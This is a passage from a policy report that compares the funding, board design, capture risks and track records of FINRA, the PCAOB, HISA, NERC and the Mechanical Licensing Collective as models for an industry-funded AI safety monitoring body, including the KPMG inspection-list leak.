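If A stopped paying under the revenue formula, the body would lose $75 million a year. The remaining $75 million would not even cover staff costs. Charging the shortfall to the other four would double their bills. If C stopped paying under the compute formula, the body would lose $52.5 million, and the others' bills would rise by 54%.

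HISA has faced a milder version of this. Churchill Downs paid nothing for 2025 and wanted a court to rule on the formula before it resumed payments. HISA filed a complaint in February 2026, and in March a panel of its board ordered the company to pay about $5.3 million within ten days or lose the right to send its races to betting sites in other states, according to Daily Racing Form's *HISA* (2026). The Kentucky Derby was less than seven weeks away, and people had bet $222.6 million on the previous year's race, mostly from out of state. The two sides settled a week after the order, and HISA dropped the case, according to Daily Racing Form's *Churchill Downs Inc. Gets Symbolic Victory in HISA Suit* (2026).

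The sum in dispute was less than 9% of HISA's net charges for 2025, so HISA could wait more than a year for its money. An AI body that depended on one company for half its income would need a large reserve to do the same. FINRA's board aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserve. By that standard, the AI body would hold $150 million, enough to replace A's payments for two years. FINRA's reserve originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, but a new body would have to build its own from an extra charge in its first years.

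The statute could also require companies to pay while they challenge a bill in court, with a refund and interest if they win. The supervising agency could then sue for an unpaid levy as an ordinary debt, which would be a more credible threat than taking company A's models off the market over a bill equal to about eleven hours of its revenue.

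## Do the companies that pay for the body come to control it?

Companies that pay for a regulator sometimes come to control it, but the clearest cases involve companies that could stop paying or take their fees to another regulator. A compulsory levy paid to a single body prevents both. Companies can also gain influence by holding seats on the body's board, offering jobs to its staff and controlling technical information. They can also push for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves.

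### Two views of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer a few cents, so only the companies lobby. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, fixed prices, and barriers against new companies and substitutes for their products.

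If the theory is entirely right, good design can do little to prevent capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss rejected that conclusion in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited. They treat capture as a matter of degree. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a different regulator, and weak when the industry shifts the rules in its favor but the public still gains overall. Better design can reduce the damage from weak capture.

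Carpenter and Moss also require more than a lenient decision as proof of capture. An investigator has to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Accusations of capture often fail to prove the last point.

### Who sits on the board

FINRA says its 22-member board consists of ten industry governors, eleven public governors and the chief executive, though Thomas counts twelve public governors. By FINRA's count, the public governors hold exactly half the seats, so they need the support of the chief executive or an industry governor to win a contested vote. The current chair is an executive at the brokerage Raymond James.

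FINRA's member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints all the other governors except the chief executive, choosing from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, according to its election notice (FINRA, 2026). Each group elects three governors, so a large firm has about 18 times as much voting power as a small one.

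A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage, but may have had one in the past. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Their knowledge of the business is useful, but their presence also helps explain the worry that Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift," in which the board's priorities can move away from the public's as the public members' own conflicts of interest change.

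The other bodies have stricter rules.

| Body | Board | Limit on industry influence | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 10 industry, 11 public, chief executive | Public governors have no current material tie to a brokerage | Firms elect seven, the board appoints most of the rest |
| PCAOB | 5 full-time members | Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants | SEC |
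| HISA | 9 members | Five come from outside the horse industry | The board, advised by an independent nominating committee |
| NERC | Independent trustees and the chief executive | No trustee may have ties to grid companies | A committee representing NERC's members |

An accountant who chairs the PCAOB must also have stopped practicing at least five years before taking the post. The Mechanical Licensing Collective goes further and gives the companies that pay for it no vote.

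NERC shows the limits of an independent board. Its trustees have no stake in the industry, but they can normally adopt a standard only after the industry has voted for it. The companies therefore have a great deal of control over which standards reach the board, even though they have little control over who sits on it.

### When a company can take its fees elsewhere

Before it collapsed in September 2008, Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the banks it supervised. The bank's fees made up 12 to 15% of the agency's budget, according to a statement at a 2010 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* says that the agency found more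 than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but took no formal enforcement action.

A savings bank could change its charter and move to another regulator, which would then receive its fees. Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, writes that the savings banks' regulator apparently tried to attract fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation. Similarly, in auditing before 2002, the accounting profession cut off money for reviews it disliked. In both cases the regulator had reason to fear losing its income.

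The Washington Mutual case does not prove that the fees caused the leniency, because regulators funded in other ways made similar mistakes. Congress sets the SEC's budget, yet the SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In exchange, it gained new powers to oversee them, which Kwak says it barely used.

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 crisis because bond issuers paid for the ratings. The comparison fits a market in which AI developers choose their evaluators, but less so a compulsory levy, because a developer that dislikes its results cannot hire someone else. Having several specialized AI regulators, as the Cato Institute essay proposes, would bring back some of the risk, and the essay itself warns that developers might look for the most lenient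 one.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The best-documented case of influence through staff began in September 2014, when the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%, up from 34% a year earlier). KPMG then hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which the firm admitted the facts.

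Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. On his first day as a KPMG partner, senior colleagues asked him over lunch whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality, reminded him the next day who was paying his salary. Within days the partners had the whole list. They could do little with it, because KPMG had already locked almost all the files for those audits.

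Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, sent Sweet confidential documents while Sweet was helping her get a job at KPMG. She joined the firm that August. The most damaging leak came from her friend Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion. On March 28, 2016, Wada read her the names of 13 KPMG clients over the phone.

KPMG had already issued its opinions on those clients' accounts, but auditing standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. KPMG staff used the remaining time to review the files of seven banks on the list and suggest changes for the audit teams to make. A partner hid the purpose by telling colleagues that the work was part of a routine program covering 35 banks.

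The inspectors then found no problems with how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often done badly. They singled out two of the audits as examples of high quality. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them.

In February 2017 Wada passed along the next list, which covered 47 audits that were still under way. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use." But one partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

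KPMG's $50 million settlement also required it to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The firm now locks its files within two business days of issuing an opinion. Compliance Week reported that the SEC indefinitely barred two of the partners, David Britt and Thomas Whittle, from practicing before it, and that a judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison. KPMG's former head of audit learned of the leak in March 2016 and at first did nothing. The PCAOB later fined him in its first case for failure to supervise, and the penalty was its largest yet in a settlement with an individual, according to JD Supra.

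The criminal cases failed after a federal appeals court held in 2022 that confidential regulatory information does not count as "property" under the wire fraud law. Prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power," as quoted in Law360's *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*. By March 2024 the courts had thrown out the convictions of the four people who pleaded guilty, and the government had dropped its charges against Middendorf and Wada, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison. An AI statute should therefore make it a specific crime to leak or use the body's unpublished tests, whether or not they count as property.

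The ten replacement audits also suggest a way to detect leaks. An AI body could keep a second set of safety tests, known to different staff, and occasionally run both sets on the same model. If the model did much better on the first set, the body would have reason to investigate.

### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

After the leak, the PCAOB barred senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspected. By January 2018, a new chairman was already reviewing the ban (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*).

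The KPMG staff broke explicit rules. The more common worry is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them later, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors must examine in turn, on a fixed schedule. Neither the banks nor the supervisors choose who examines next, so the study could compare how state and federal supervisors apply identical rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors.

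State supervisors' leniency was associated with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid, according to the study's summary, *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*. The researchers found no support for revolving doors as the cause. They attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staffing and funding. A national AI body could face similar pressure, since slowing down a leading developer might look like damage to the country's economy.

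Another study, summarized in National Affairs' *Have Some Money*, suggests that financial firms hire former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk. It found little direct evidence that regulators favored these firms by acting against them less often or fining them less. These findings don't rule out subtler influence, such as a regulator deciding not to write a rule, which is harder to count than fines.

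Kwak calls one such influence cultural capture. Regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. This can happen without any job offer, so a ban on moving between jobs at the regulator and in the industry would not prevent it.

A ban would still be worth having in AI, because the body would recruit from very few employers. It would have to be in the statute or the body's own rules, since employees of a private nonprofit generally fall outside the federal ethics laws for government staff. The body could pay people during the waiting period so that the ban did not deter recruits. At Thomas's benchmark salary of $1 million, paying ten departing employees for a year would cost $10 million, or about 7% of the $150 million budget in the earlier example. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers and scholarships in exchange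 for service, so that evaluators would not treat the job as a stop on the way to a frontier company.

### Borrowed expertise and borrowed rules

A new body starts with little knowledge of its own. When the PCAOB opened, it took over standards that the accounting profession had written for itself. It has largely kept them, and some make it hard to hold auditors to account, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the Board. An AI body that started from the companies' planned Standards Authority would also inherit the industry's rules. Google's plan depends even more on the industry's work, because it initially holds each developer to its own safety framework.

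Thomas would have permanent staff draft the rules, helped by people on loan from member companies. The loans would keep the staff up to date but would also let companies shape a rule long before the board saw it. The horse-racing statute guards against such influence by requiring independent members to outnumber industry members four to three on each of HISA's standing committees and to hold a majority on the board. An AI statute could set the same ratio for drafting committees and require the body to publish each company's suggested changes.

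### An industry with five large companies

Auditing is a better guide than brokerage to an industry with so few firms. The four largest audit firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). KPMG, one of the four, kept its registration. Shutting it down would have left its clients to find new auditors among three main rivals, some of which might already have had conflicts of interest.

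The AI companies would have more leverage than the auditors, because one company might pay half the levy on developers and because the companies hold most of the technical knowledge.

Thomas thinks competition among the companies makes it harder for them to control the body. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want the body to enforce it against the rest. A developer that already spends heavily on testing, for example, would gain if its rivals had to do the same.

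Relying on rivalry to keep the companies in check would be risky. The big accounting firms were rivals too, but they went easy on one another in the peer reviews before 2002 because each knew that the firm it criticized might review it next. Five AI companies that meet on the same board for years could reach a similar understanding. Rivalry is more useful as a source of tips, which companies could send to the staff in confidence, than as a substitute for inspections.

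Having few members does make the body easier to watch. Thomas points out that Bernie Madoff could hide his vast investment fraud among thousands of brokerages, while the public and the supervising agency could follow a dozen AI developers closely.

Thomas also thinks large AI companies would gain little by using rules to burden smaller ones, because anyone building a frontier model already spends billions of dollars on computing. This argument is persuasive for the cost of paperwork and testing, but less so for open-weight models, which compete with the large companies' paid services and are the kind of substitute that Stigler expected an industry to suppress. A rule requiring every developer to be able to switch off a released model might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also ban open-weight competitors. Thomas reduces the temptation to use rules this way by giving the agency,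 rather than the industry body, control over the rules for open-weight models.

### Would Thomas's board resist capture?

Thomas wants members to elect the industry governors because a company with its own seat could push for rules that favor it. Elections work for FINRA, which has thousands of voters and only seven elected seats. If five companies elected five governors, each company would probably still end up with its own seat. Under simple majority voting, three cooperating companies could fill all five seats. Thomas would allow one seat per founding company at first and switch to elections once membership passed a threshold, but an industry of a dozen companies might never reach it.

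Investment ties between the companies, such as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, add to the problem. The statute could count companies with large stakes in one another as one voter. This would also prevent a few corporate groups from holding most of the votes, as in the Audit Trail.

Two-sided approval of independent governors has a more serious weakness. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and Thomas wants the industry governors to approve them too so that the industry respects them. But any three of the five industry governors could then block a candidate they expected to be tough. The rule is still worth keeping in some form, because it would also stop a politically motivated agency from filling the board with its allies. Congress could limit the industry governors to one or two rejections per vacancy, after which the independent governors would decide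 alone.

The rule cannot work for the first board because there would be no sitting governors to vote. Thomas suggests that Congress name the first independent governors or set up a selection committee that includes the industry, the agency, civil society and politicians. That choice is especially important because the first independent governors would help choose their successors.

Thomas would give governors staggered terms of more than four years. If terms lasted five years and an equal share of the board left each year, four-fifths of the seats would still open during one presidential term. A majority would stay in place for those four years only if terms were longer than eight years. Long terms also protect governors from the industry, but only if the terms cannot be renewed, because under Thomas's rules a governor who wanted a second term would need the votes of the industry governors.

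FINRA's definition of independence would also be too narrow for an AI body, because it is based on current business ties and many AI experts have left a developer but still own its shares. The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* bars Board members and professional staff from having most kinds of financial claims on a former employer. An AI statute could copy that rule and require governors to sell their shares in AI companies.

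Nguyen and colleagues would rely less on the board. They want AI companies to pay for shared testing tools, but only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This would weaken the companies' influence over the most important rules, but the most likely outside source is Congress, which can cut off the money. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes another option, for an AI research institute, which is an endowment that funders could not take back. If the endowment could spend 4% a year, a standards unit costing $20 million annually would need $500 million.

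They would also tie each company's funding to access to its models, including internal ones, under multi-year agreements. A statute would make both funding and access compulsory, so this condition matters most for voluntary bodies such as the Standards Authority, where a company could otherwise keep paying while it quietly stopped sharing its models.

### Control by politicians

Politicians can also take over a regulator. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, lasted less than two years before the government repurposed it, as the Technology Policy Institute notes. The Trump administration then replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI* (2026).

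Thomas proposes that only the industry body's board should be able to remove board members. FINRA's directors have less protection, since the SEC can remove them. Even if the courts accepted Thomas's rule, the agency could veto candidates and refuse to approve a budget. The rule would also make it harder to remove a board that the industry had captured.

The PCAOB shows what happens when the supervising agency controls the board. After a new chairman took over in January 2018, the Board dismissed seven senior employees without telling the rest of the staff why. According to a governance review published by the House Financial Services Committee, the Board's goals were worthwhile, but its methods had worsened an atmosphere of "fear and distrust." The SEC removed that chairman in 2021, under a Democratic president. The next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the SEC chairman's request in 2025,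 under a Republican president. According to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026), audit firms had opposed Williams's proposal to give auditors a stronger duty to detect fraud and illegal activity.

The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members and cut its budget and staff. In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the four largest audit firms. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in only 8% of the audits they examined, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year.

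George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the drop was too large to be chance and went well beyond the earlier trend, which pointed to a rate of 14 to 17%. The Board dated its Ernst & Young report two months later than its first two. The Board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at Ernst & Young. Kramer suspected that the Board or the SEC had removed some of the inspectors' findings, but conceded that this was speculation.

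The firms may have done better audits, or the PCAOB may have chosen easier ones to inspect. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a reason to investigate rather than proof of capture. It is also hard to tell whether politicians or the industry would be to blame, since a government that favors deregulation may give companies what they want without being asked.

The law keeps draft inspection reports secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question. An AI body could avoid the same doubts by publishing, for each developer, how many violations its inspectors proposed and how many of those the board or the agency removed. These counts would not reveal a model's weaknesses.

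## Have these bodies achieved what they were created to do?

The PCAOB has the best evidence of success. Several studies found that audits improved once its inspectors could inspect them. Horse deaths have fallen since HISA took over racetrack safety, but they were already falling. The evidence is less favorable for FINRA, because brokers with misconduct records often stay in the business and offend again. NERC took nearly twelve years to turn a warning about frozen power plants into a mandatory rule. The Mechanical Licensing Collective matches most royalties to their owners, but nobody has a good measure of how well the old system did.

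### Horse deaths before and after HISA

HISA has the easiest outcome to count, which is horse deaths from racing. The Jockey Club, which keeps the thoroughbred breed registry, has recorded these deaths across North America since 2009. It counts horses that die, or that vets put down, within 72 hours of a race because of an injury. According to Equibase's *Racing Fatalities Drop to Lowest Recorded Level*, the rate fell from 2.00 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2009 to 1.39 in 2021. That drop came before HISA's safety rules took effect in July 2022.

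| Period | All recorded North American tracks | HISA tracks | US tracks outside HISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.00 | | |
| 2014 | 1.89 | | |
| 2021 | 1.39 | | |
| 2022 | 1.25 | | |
| 2023 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| 2024 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| 2025 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| January–March 2026 | | 0.95 | |
| April–June 2026 | | 1.01 | |

HISA (2025) put the 2024 rate at its tracks 35% below the 2021 rate. But the 2021 rate covers every track in the database, including the more dangerous ones that later stayed outside HISA's authority. Across all recorded tracks, the rate fell 20% from 2021 to 2024.

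Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. From 2009 to 2021 the rate dropped by about 3% a year, and at that pace it would have reached 1.23 in 2025. A trend line that starts in 2014, just before the decline sped up, gives 1.17. The actual rate was 1.07, so the older trend accounts for between half and 70% of the improvement since 2021. The *Daily Racing Form* reports that most racing officials credit the long decline to stricter veterinary and medication rules. It adds that trainers and track executives have become more aware of how deaths damage the sport's image.

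Tracks outside HISA, in states such as Louisiana, Texas and West Virginia, offer a comparison group. HISA's rate was 25% lower than theirs in 2023, 49% lower in 2024 and 14% lower in 2025, based on figures from HISA (2024), Equibase and TrueNicks' *Improving Safety*. The comparison starts in 2023, so the outside tracks may have been more dangerous all along. HISA (2026) suggests that its rules also made the outside tracks safer, because people and horses move between the two groups. But HISA also complains that outside tracks welcome people who have broken its rules. If risky trainers move there, the gap could widen without racing as a whole becoming safer.

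The evidence is better for HISA's rule on claiming races. In these races the horses are for sale, and a buyer must commit before the start, so an owner can use the race to sell a horse with a hidden injury. HISA's rule cancels the sale if the horse dies, leaves the track in a van, bleeds, tests positive for a banned substance or goes on the vets' list of unfit horses. *Novel risk factors associated with fatal musculoskeletal injury in Thoroughbreds* (Bennet and Parkin, 2025) analyzed 3.85 million starts from 2009 to 2023 and found that, after adjusting for 19 other factors, the odds of a fatal injury were 24% lower under HISA's rule than at tracks with no such rule.

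That figure may overstate HISA's effect. The model did not adjust for the year of the race, and HISA's version of the rule existed only at the end of the period, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes made around the same time. Two milder state versions were also associated with lower odds, by 15% and 18%, and their margins of error overlap with HISA's. The Jockey Club funded the study.

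State racing regulators, who lost much of their power to HISA, dispute that it has achieved much. An October 2025 critique by their association describes the fatality rate as largely unchanged, because 99.87% of starts ended without a death in 2022 and 99.90% in 2024. But those percentages amount to a drop from 1.3 deaths per 1,000 starts to 1.0. The association also counted 13 more deaths in 2024 than HISA had reported. Even so, the states' own figures add up to 240 deaths in 2022 and 174 in 2024, a fall from 1.23 to 0.99 per 1,000 starts.

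Differences in definition seem to explain most of the missing deaths. HISA's director of operations explained in TDN's *HISA's Fatality Stats* that its count leaves out mixed-breed races and horses that have never completed an official timed workout. Each track reports its own deaths, normally within 24 hours, and HISA checks the reports against compulsory post-mortem examinations and the Jockey Club's separate count. The association's president accepted that the definitions might explain the missing deaths in some places but had not checked.

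The critics have a stronger point about cost. HISA charged the industry $59.8 million in 2024. At the 2022 death rate, 216 horses would have died in races in 2024, instead of 174. Even if HISA prevented all 42 of those deaths, it cost about $1.4 million for each one, although the money also paid for drug testing.

The results on doping are harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of blood and urine tests after races fell by 46%. Tests away from race days rose by more than 40% and reached every state under HISA's rules, including five that had previously done none. The laboratories found no substance that the state programs had not already found. This could mean either that few people use new drugs or that the tests miss them.

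The 2026 figures add little evidence so far. The rate for April to June was 18.5% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, but DRF's *Fatalities at HISA tracks drop during first quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a first-quarter rate of 0.95, up from 0.85 a year earlier. The percentages published by HISA (2026) imply 41 deaths in the second quarter, and a count that small can easily change by six or more by chance.

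A new charity, the HISA Equine Recovery Foundation, also lowered the second-quarter death count. It pays to treat horses with career-ending injuries, and it saved two that vets would otherwise have put down. Without it, the rate would have been 1.06. Saving these horses did not make racing safer, because the injuries still happened.

### Audits the PCAOB could and could not inspect

Researchers can separate the PCAOB's effect from other trends more convincingly, because its inspections reached some audit firms earlier than others and some countries kept its inspectors out. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) used the differences in timing to study how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its earnings announcement, for a given gap between its profit and analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the accounts more, the same gap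 should move the price further.

After inspections began, the price response to a surprise grew by almost 20% relative to a control group of US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the Board was not yet inspecting. A surprise that previously moved the price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

The main weakness of this finding is that other changes after Enron could explain it. The law that created the PCAOB also tightened companies' internal controls, and companies may have become more careful without any new regulator. However, Gipper and colleagues found an even stronger effect among companies exempt from the main internal-control audit requirement. The Board also spread small audit firms' first inspections over three years, and the researchers found a similar result when they compared small firms inspected early with those inspected later. Still, the study measures investors' confidence,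 which is only indirect evidence that the accounts were more accurate. Gipper and Leuz had also held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the Board could inspect with foreign auditors whose governments refused inspections. The two groups looked similar before inspections began. Afterward, the auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. The difference appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator. The study's weakness is that governments chose whether to let inspectors in, and those that agreed may have been improving their financial rules in other ways.

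Two related studies had similar findings. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its work for clients with no US listing, whose audits the Board does not oversee. This suggests that the firms changed their general practices, not just the files an inspector might open. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* found that foreign companies could raise money more cheaply if their auditors' home countries allowed inspections. The benefit was smaller for already well-governed companies.

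In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 act. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got tougher audits from their new auditors. The study cannot separate the PCAOB's effect from that of the rest of the act. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox examined inspections specifically. They found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's work, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on the internal controls of clients whose accounts contained errors, and charged higher fees.

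Almost all of this evidence comes from roughly the Board's first decade, so it cannot show whether inspections have worked as well since the recent cuts to the Board's staff and budget.

### Brokers who offend again

FINRA has had no comparable natural experiment, because membership is compulsory. Research instead shows how much misconduct persists under its supervision. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru followed every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a misconduct record, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

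Firms did punish offenders, and about half lost their jobs. But 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm with more offenders than average. A broker could therefore stay in the industry after a serious complaint by moving to a less careful employer and taking a pay cut of about 10%.

The study's data are limited because a record may reflect a settled complaint that nobody proved, and some misconduct never produces a complaint. Brokers could also have records erased. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who succeeded in doing so were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend again. FINRA tightened the procedure for erasing records in 2023. The evidence shows that the power to ban people for life has not kept repeat offenders out. Misconduct might well be more common without FINRA, but these data can't test that.

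Under a rule in force since 2022, FINRA every year compares the disciplinary and other adverse events at each firm with those at firms of similar size. It can order a firm that exceeds the threshold for its size to deposit cash in a restricted account, partly to ensure there is money for customers who win claims. A firm that crosses the threshold for the first time can lay off brokers instead.

The rule has made it more expensive to build a business around offenders. Its effect on customers is much less certain. A laid-off broker can apply to a firm further from the threshold, so a drop in the number of high-risk firms would not prove that customers were losing less money.

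### Twelve years to a cold-weather standard

NERC's standards became compulsory in 2007, in response to the blackout of 2003. That blackout began partly because power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. NERC already had voluntary rules, and companies had broken several of them, but nobody could fine them for it. Compulsory rules on tree trimming followed, and major lines now rarely fail because of overgrown trees, which is probably NERC's clearest success. Even with compulsory standards, a cascading failure cut off about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest in September 2011.

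NERC's record on cold weather was much worse. In February 2011, a freeze disabled so many Texas power plants that the state's grid operator had to cut off 4,000 megawatts of demand. Investigators from FERC and NERC found that plant owners had failed to prepare, much as they had before a freeze in 1989. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. After another emergency in January 2018, investigators recommended a compulsory standard, but NERC was still drafting it when the February 2021 storm hit.

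This time the operator had to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by FERC and NERC staff, attributed 44% of the power-plant failures to freezing. In 81% of those cases, the temperature was above the minimum at which the owner had said the plant could run. Fuel problems caused another 31%, and NERC has no authority over gas wells and pipelines.

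The first compulsory standard, which required owners to have cold-weather plans, took effect in April 2023, nearly twelve years after the first investigators reported. A stronger standard, which requires plants to be able to run in extreme cold, followed in October 2024. Texas moved faster on its own, passing a winterization law within four months of the storm, and inspectors were visiting plants by December 2021.

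Grid operators got through the severe cold of January 2024 without ordering blackouts. NERC's standard may have helped, but the Texas law, new generating equipment and luck with the weather may have helped too. Because storms differ, comparing one winter with another gives far weaker evidence than comparing hundreds of thousands of starts by racehorses.

### How much of the royalty money finds its owner?

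A simple measure of the Mechanical Licensing Collective's success is the share of royalties it can match to a song's owner, which it has reported as about 90%. There is no reliable industry-wide rate from before 2021 to compare this with, because each streaming service used to do its own matching. But the services handed over $424 million in older unmatched royalties in 2021, which suggests that the previous system had worked badly.

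The match rate also counts any money that has reached an owner listed in the database, so if the listing is wrong, the Collective can pay the wrong person and still record a match. On $3 billion of royalties, the remaining 10% would come to $300 million.

The services complain that costs have risen and that their levy pays for lawsuits against them. The Collective had paid out about $3 billion by 2025, and the services had contributed about $250 million by June 2026, which is roughly eight cents or less for each dollar distributed. That looks reasonable for a system that had to build a national database of song ownership. The objection to funding lawsuits against themselves is harder to answer, because the services have no vote on when the Collective sues.

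### What the better results have in common

| Body | Outcome | Check on companies' own reports | Heaviest threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Audit quality, measured indirectly | Inspectors read the files every one to three years | Loss of registration | Audits improved |
| HISA | Horse deaths | Post-mortems and a separate count | Lifetime ban | Deaths fell, partly on an older trend |
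| Mechanical Licensing Collective | Share of royalties matched | Audits of payments, at most every three years | Loss of license | About 90% matched, no baseline |
| FINRA | Complaints and disciplinary records | Examinations | Expulsion or lifetime bar | Many offenders return |
| NERC | Blackouts, which are rarely large | Periodic audits | Daily fines | Fewer tree failures, late on cold weather |

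A countable outcome helps a body find out which of its rules work. Linking canceled sales to fewer injuries required millions of recorded starts. But a countable outcome does not seem essential, since the PCAOB has the most convincing results and no simple outcome to count. Its inspectors read the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions and return on a fixed schedule.

Self-reporting is less of a problem when the reports can be checked against other evidence. HISA depends on racetracks to report deaths, but those reports can be checked against the horse's body and two other records. Texas power plant owners supplied temperature limits that nobody had adequately tested, and the storm showed that many were wrong. A monitoring body for AI would face the same difficulty with a developer's statement that its safeguards work.

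FINRA and NERC also show that heavy penalties can fail to reach the conduct or companies they need to deter. NERC could impose large daily fines, but before 2023 a plant owner who ignored the cold-weather guideline broke no mandatory winterization standard. Because standards required an industry vote, the companies that would pay for winterizing had a say in whether and when it became mandatory. FINRA often penalized individual brokers, but the firms that might hire them next had little reason to turn them away.

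Five bodies are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, and they regulate different industries. Some may appear more successful only because their results are easier to measure. The evidence is still strongest for frequent, direct inspection, because the PCAOB studies compare similar companies with and without it.

### Measuring success when disasters are rare

The harms that Thomas, Google and Hassabis most want to prevent, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, may never happen even if nobody regulates AI, so an outcome rate is of little use here. Suppose the risk of such a catastrophe were 2% a year and a monitoring body cut it to 1%. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk had fallen below 2%.

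Large blackouts pose the same problem. About 30 million people lost power in the Northeast in 1965, and about 50 million in 2003, 38 years later. If blackouts on that scale struck at random once every 38 years on average, there would be a 55% chance of getting through the 23 years since 2003 without another, even if NERC's standards had achieved nothing. The lack of another such blackout is therefore very weak evidence that the standards work.

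An AI body would have to measure inputs instead, such as how many models it inspected, how quickly developers fixed problems and how many safety tests they ran. But inputs can be misleading. HISA's post-race drug tests fell by almost half while horse deaths also fell, and the Texas plants had cold-weather limits on paper. An input is a good measure only if someone has shown that it affects the harm. Racing researchers could show this because they had 5,733 fatal injuries to study, but AI safety researchers have no comparable set of catastrophes.

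Near misses can fill part of the gap. The 2011 freeze caused far less damage than the one in 2021, but it exposed the same weakness, which investigators correctly identified. The failure was in acting on that finding. An AI body could therefore report how long it takes to make a binding rule after a serious incident reveals the need for one. By that measure, NERC took nearly twelve years on cold weather.

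A phased start would make comparisons possible, as it did for the PCAOB. The AI body could inspect some developers a year before others and see whether the first group's testing improved more. With only a dozen companies, though, one unusual developer could skew the result. The Cato Institute essay proposes comparing the regulators instead, through cross-audits and public performance measures that would expose evaluators who are too lenient or too strict. Two teams could examine the same model separately, and the body could publish how often one found a serious problem that the other missed.

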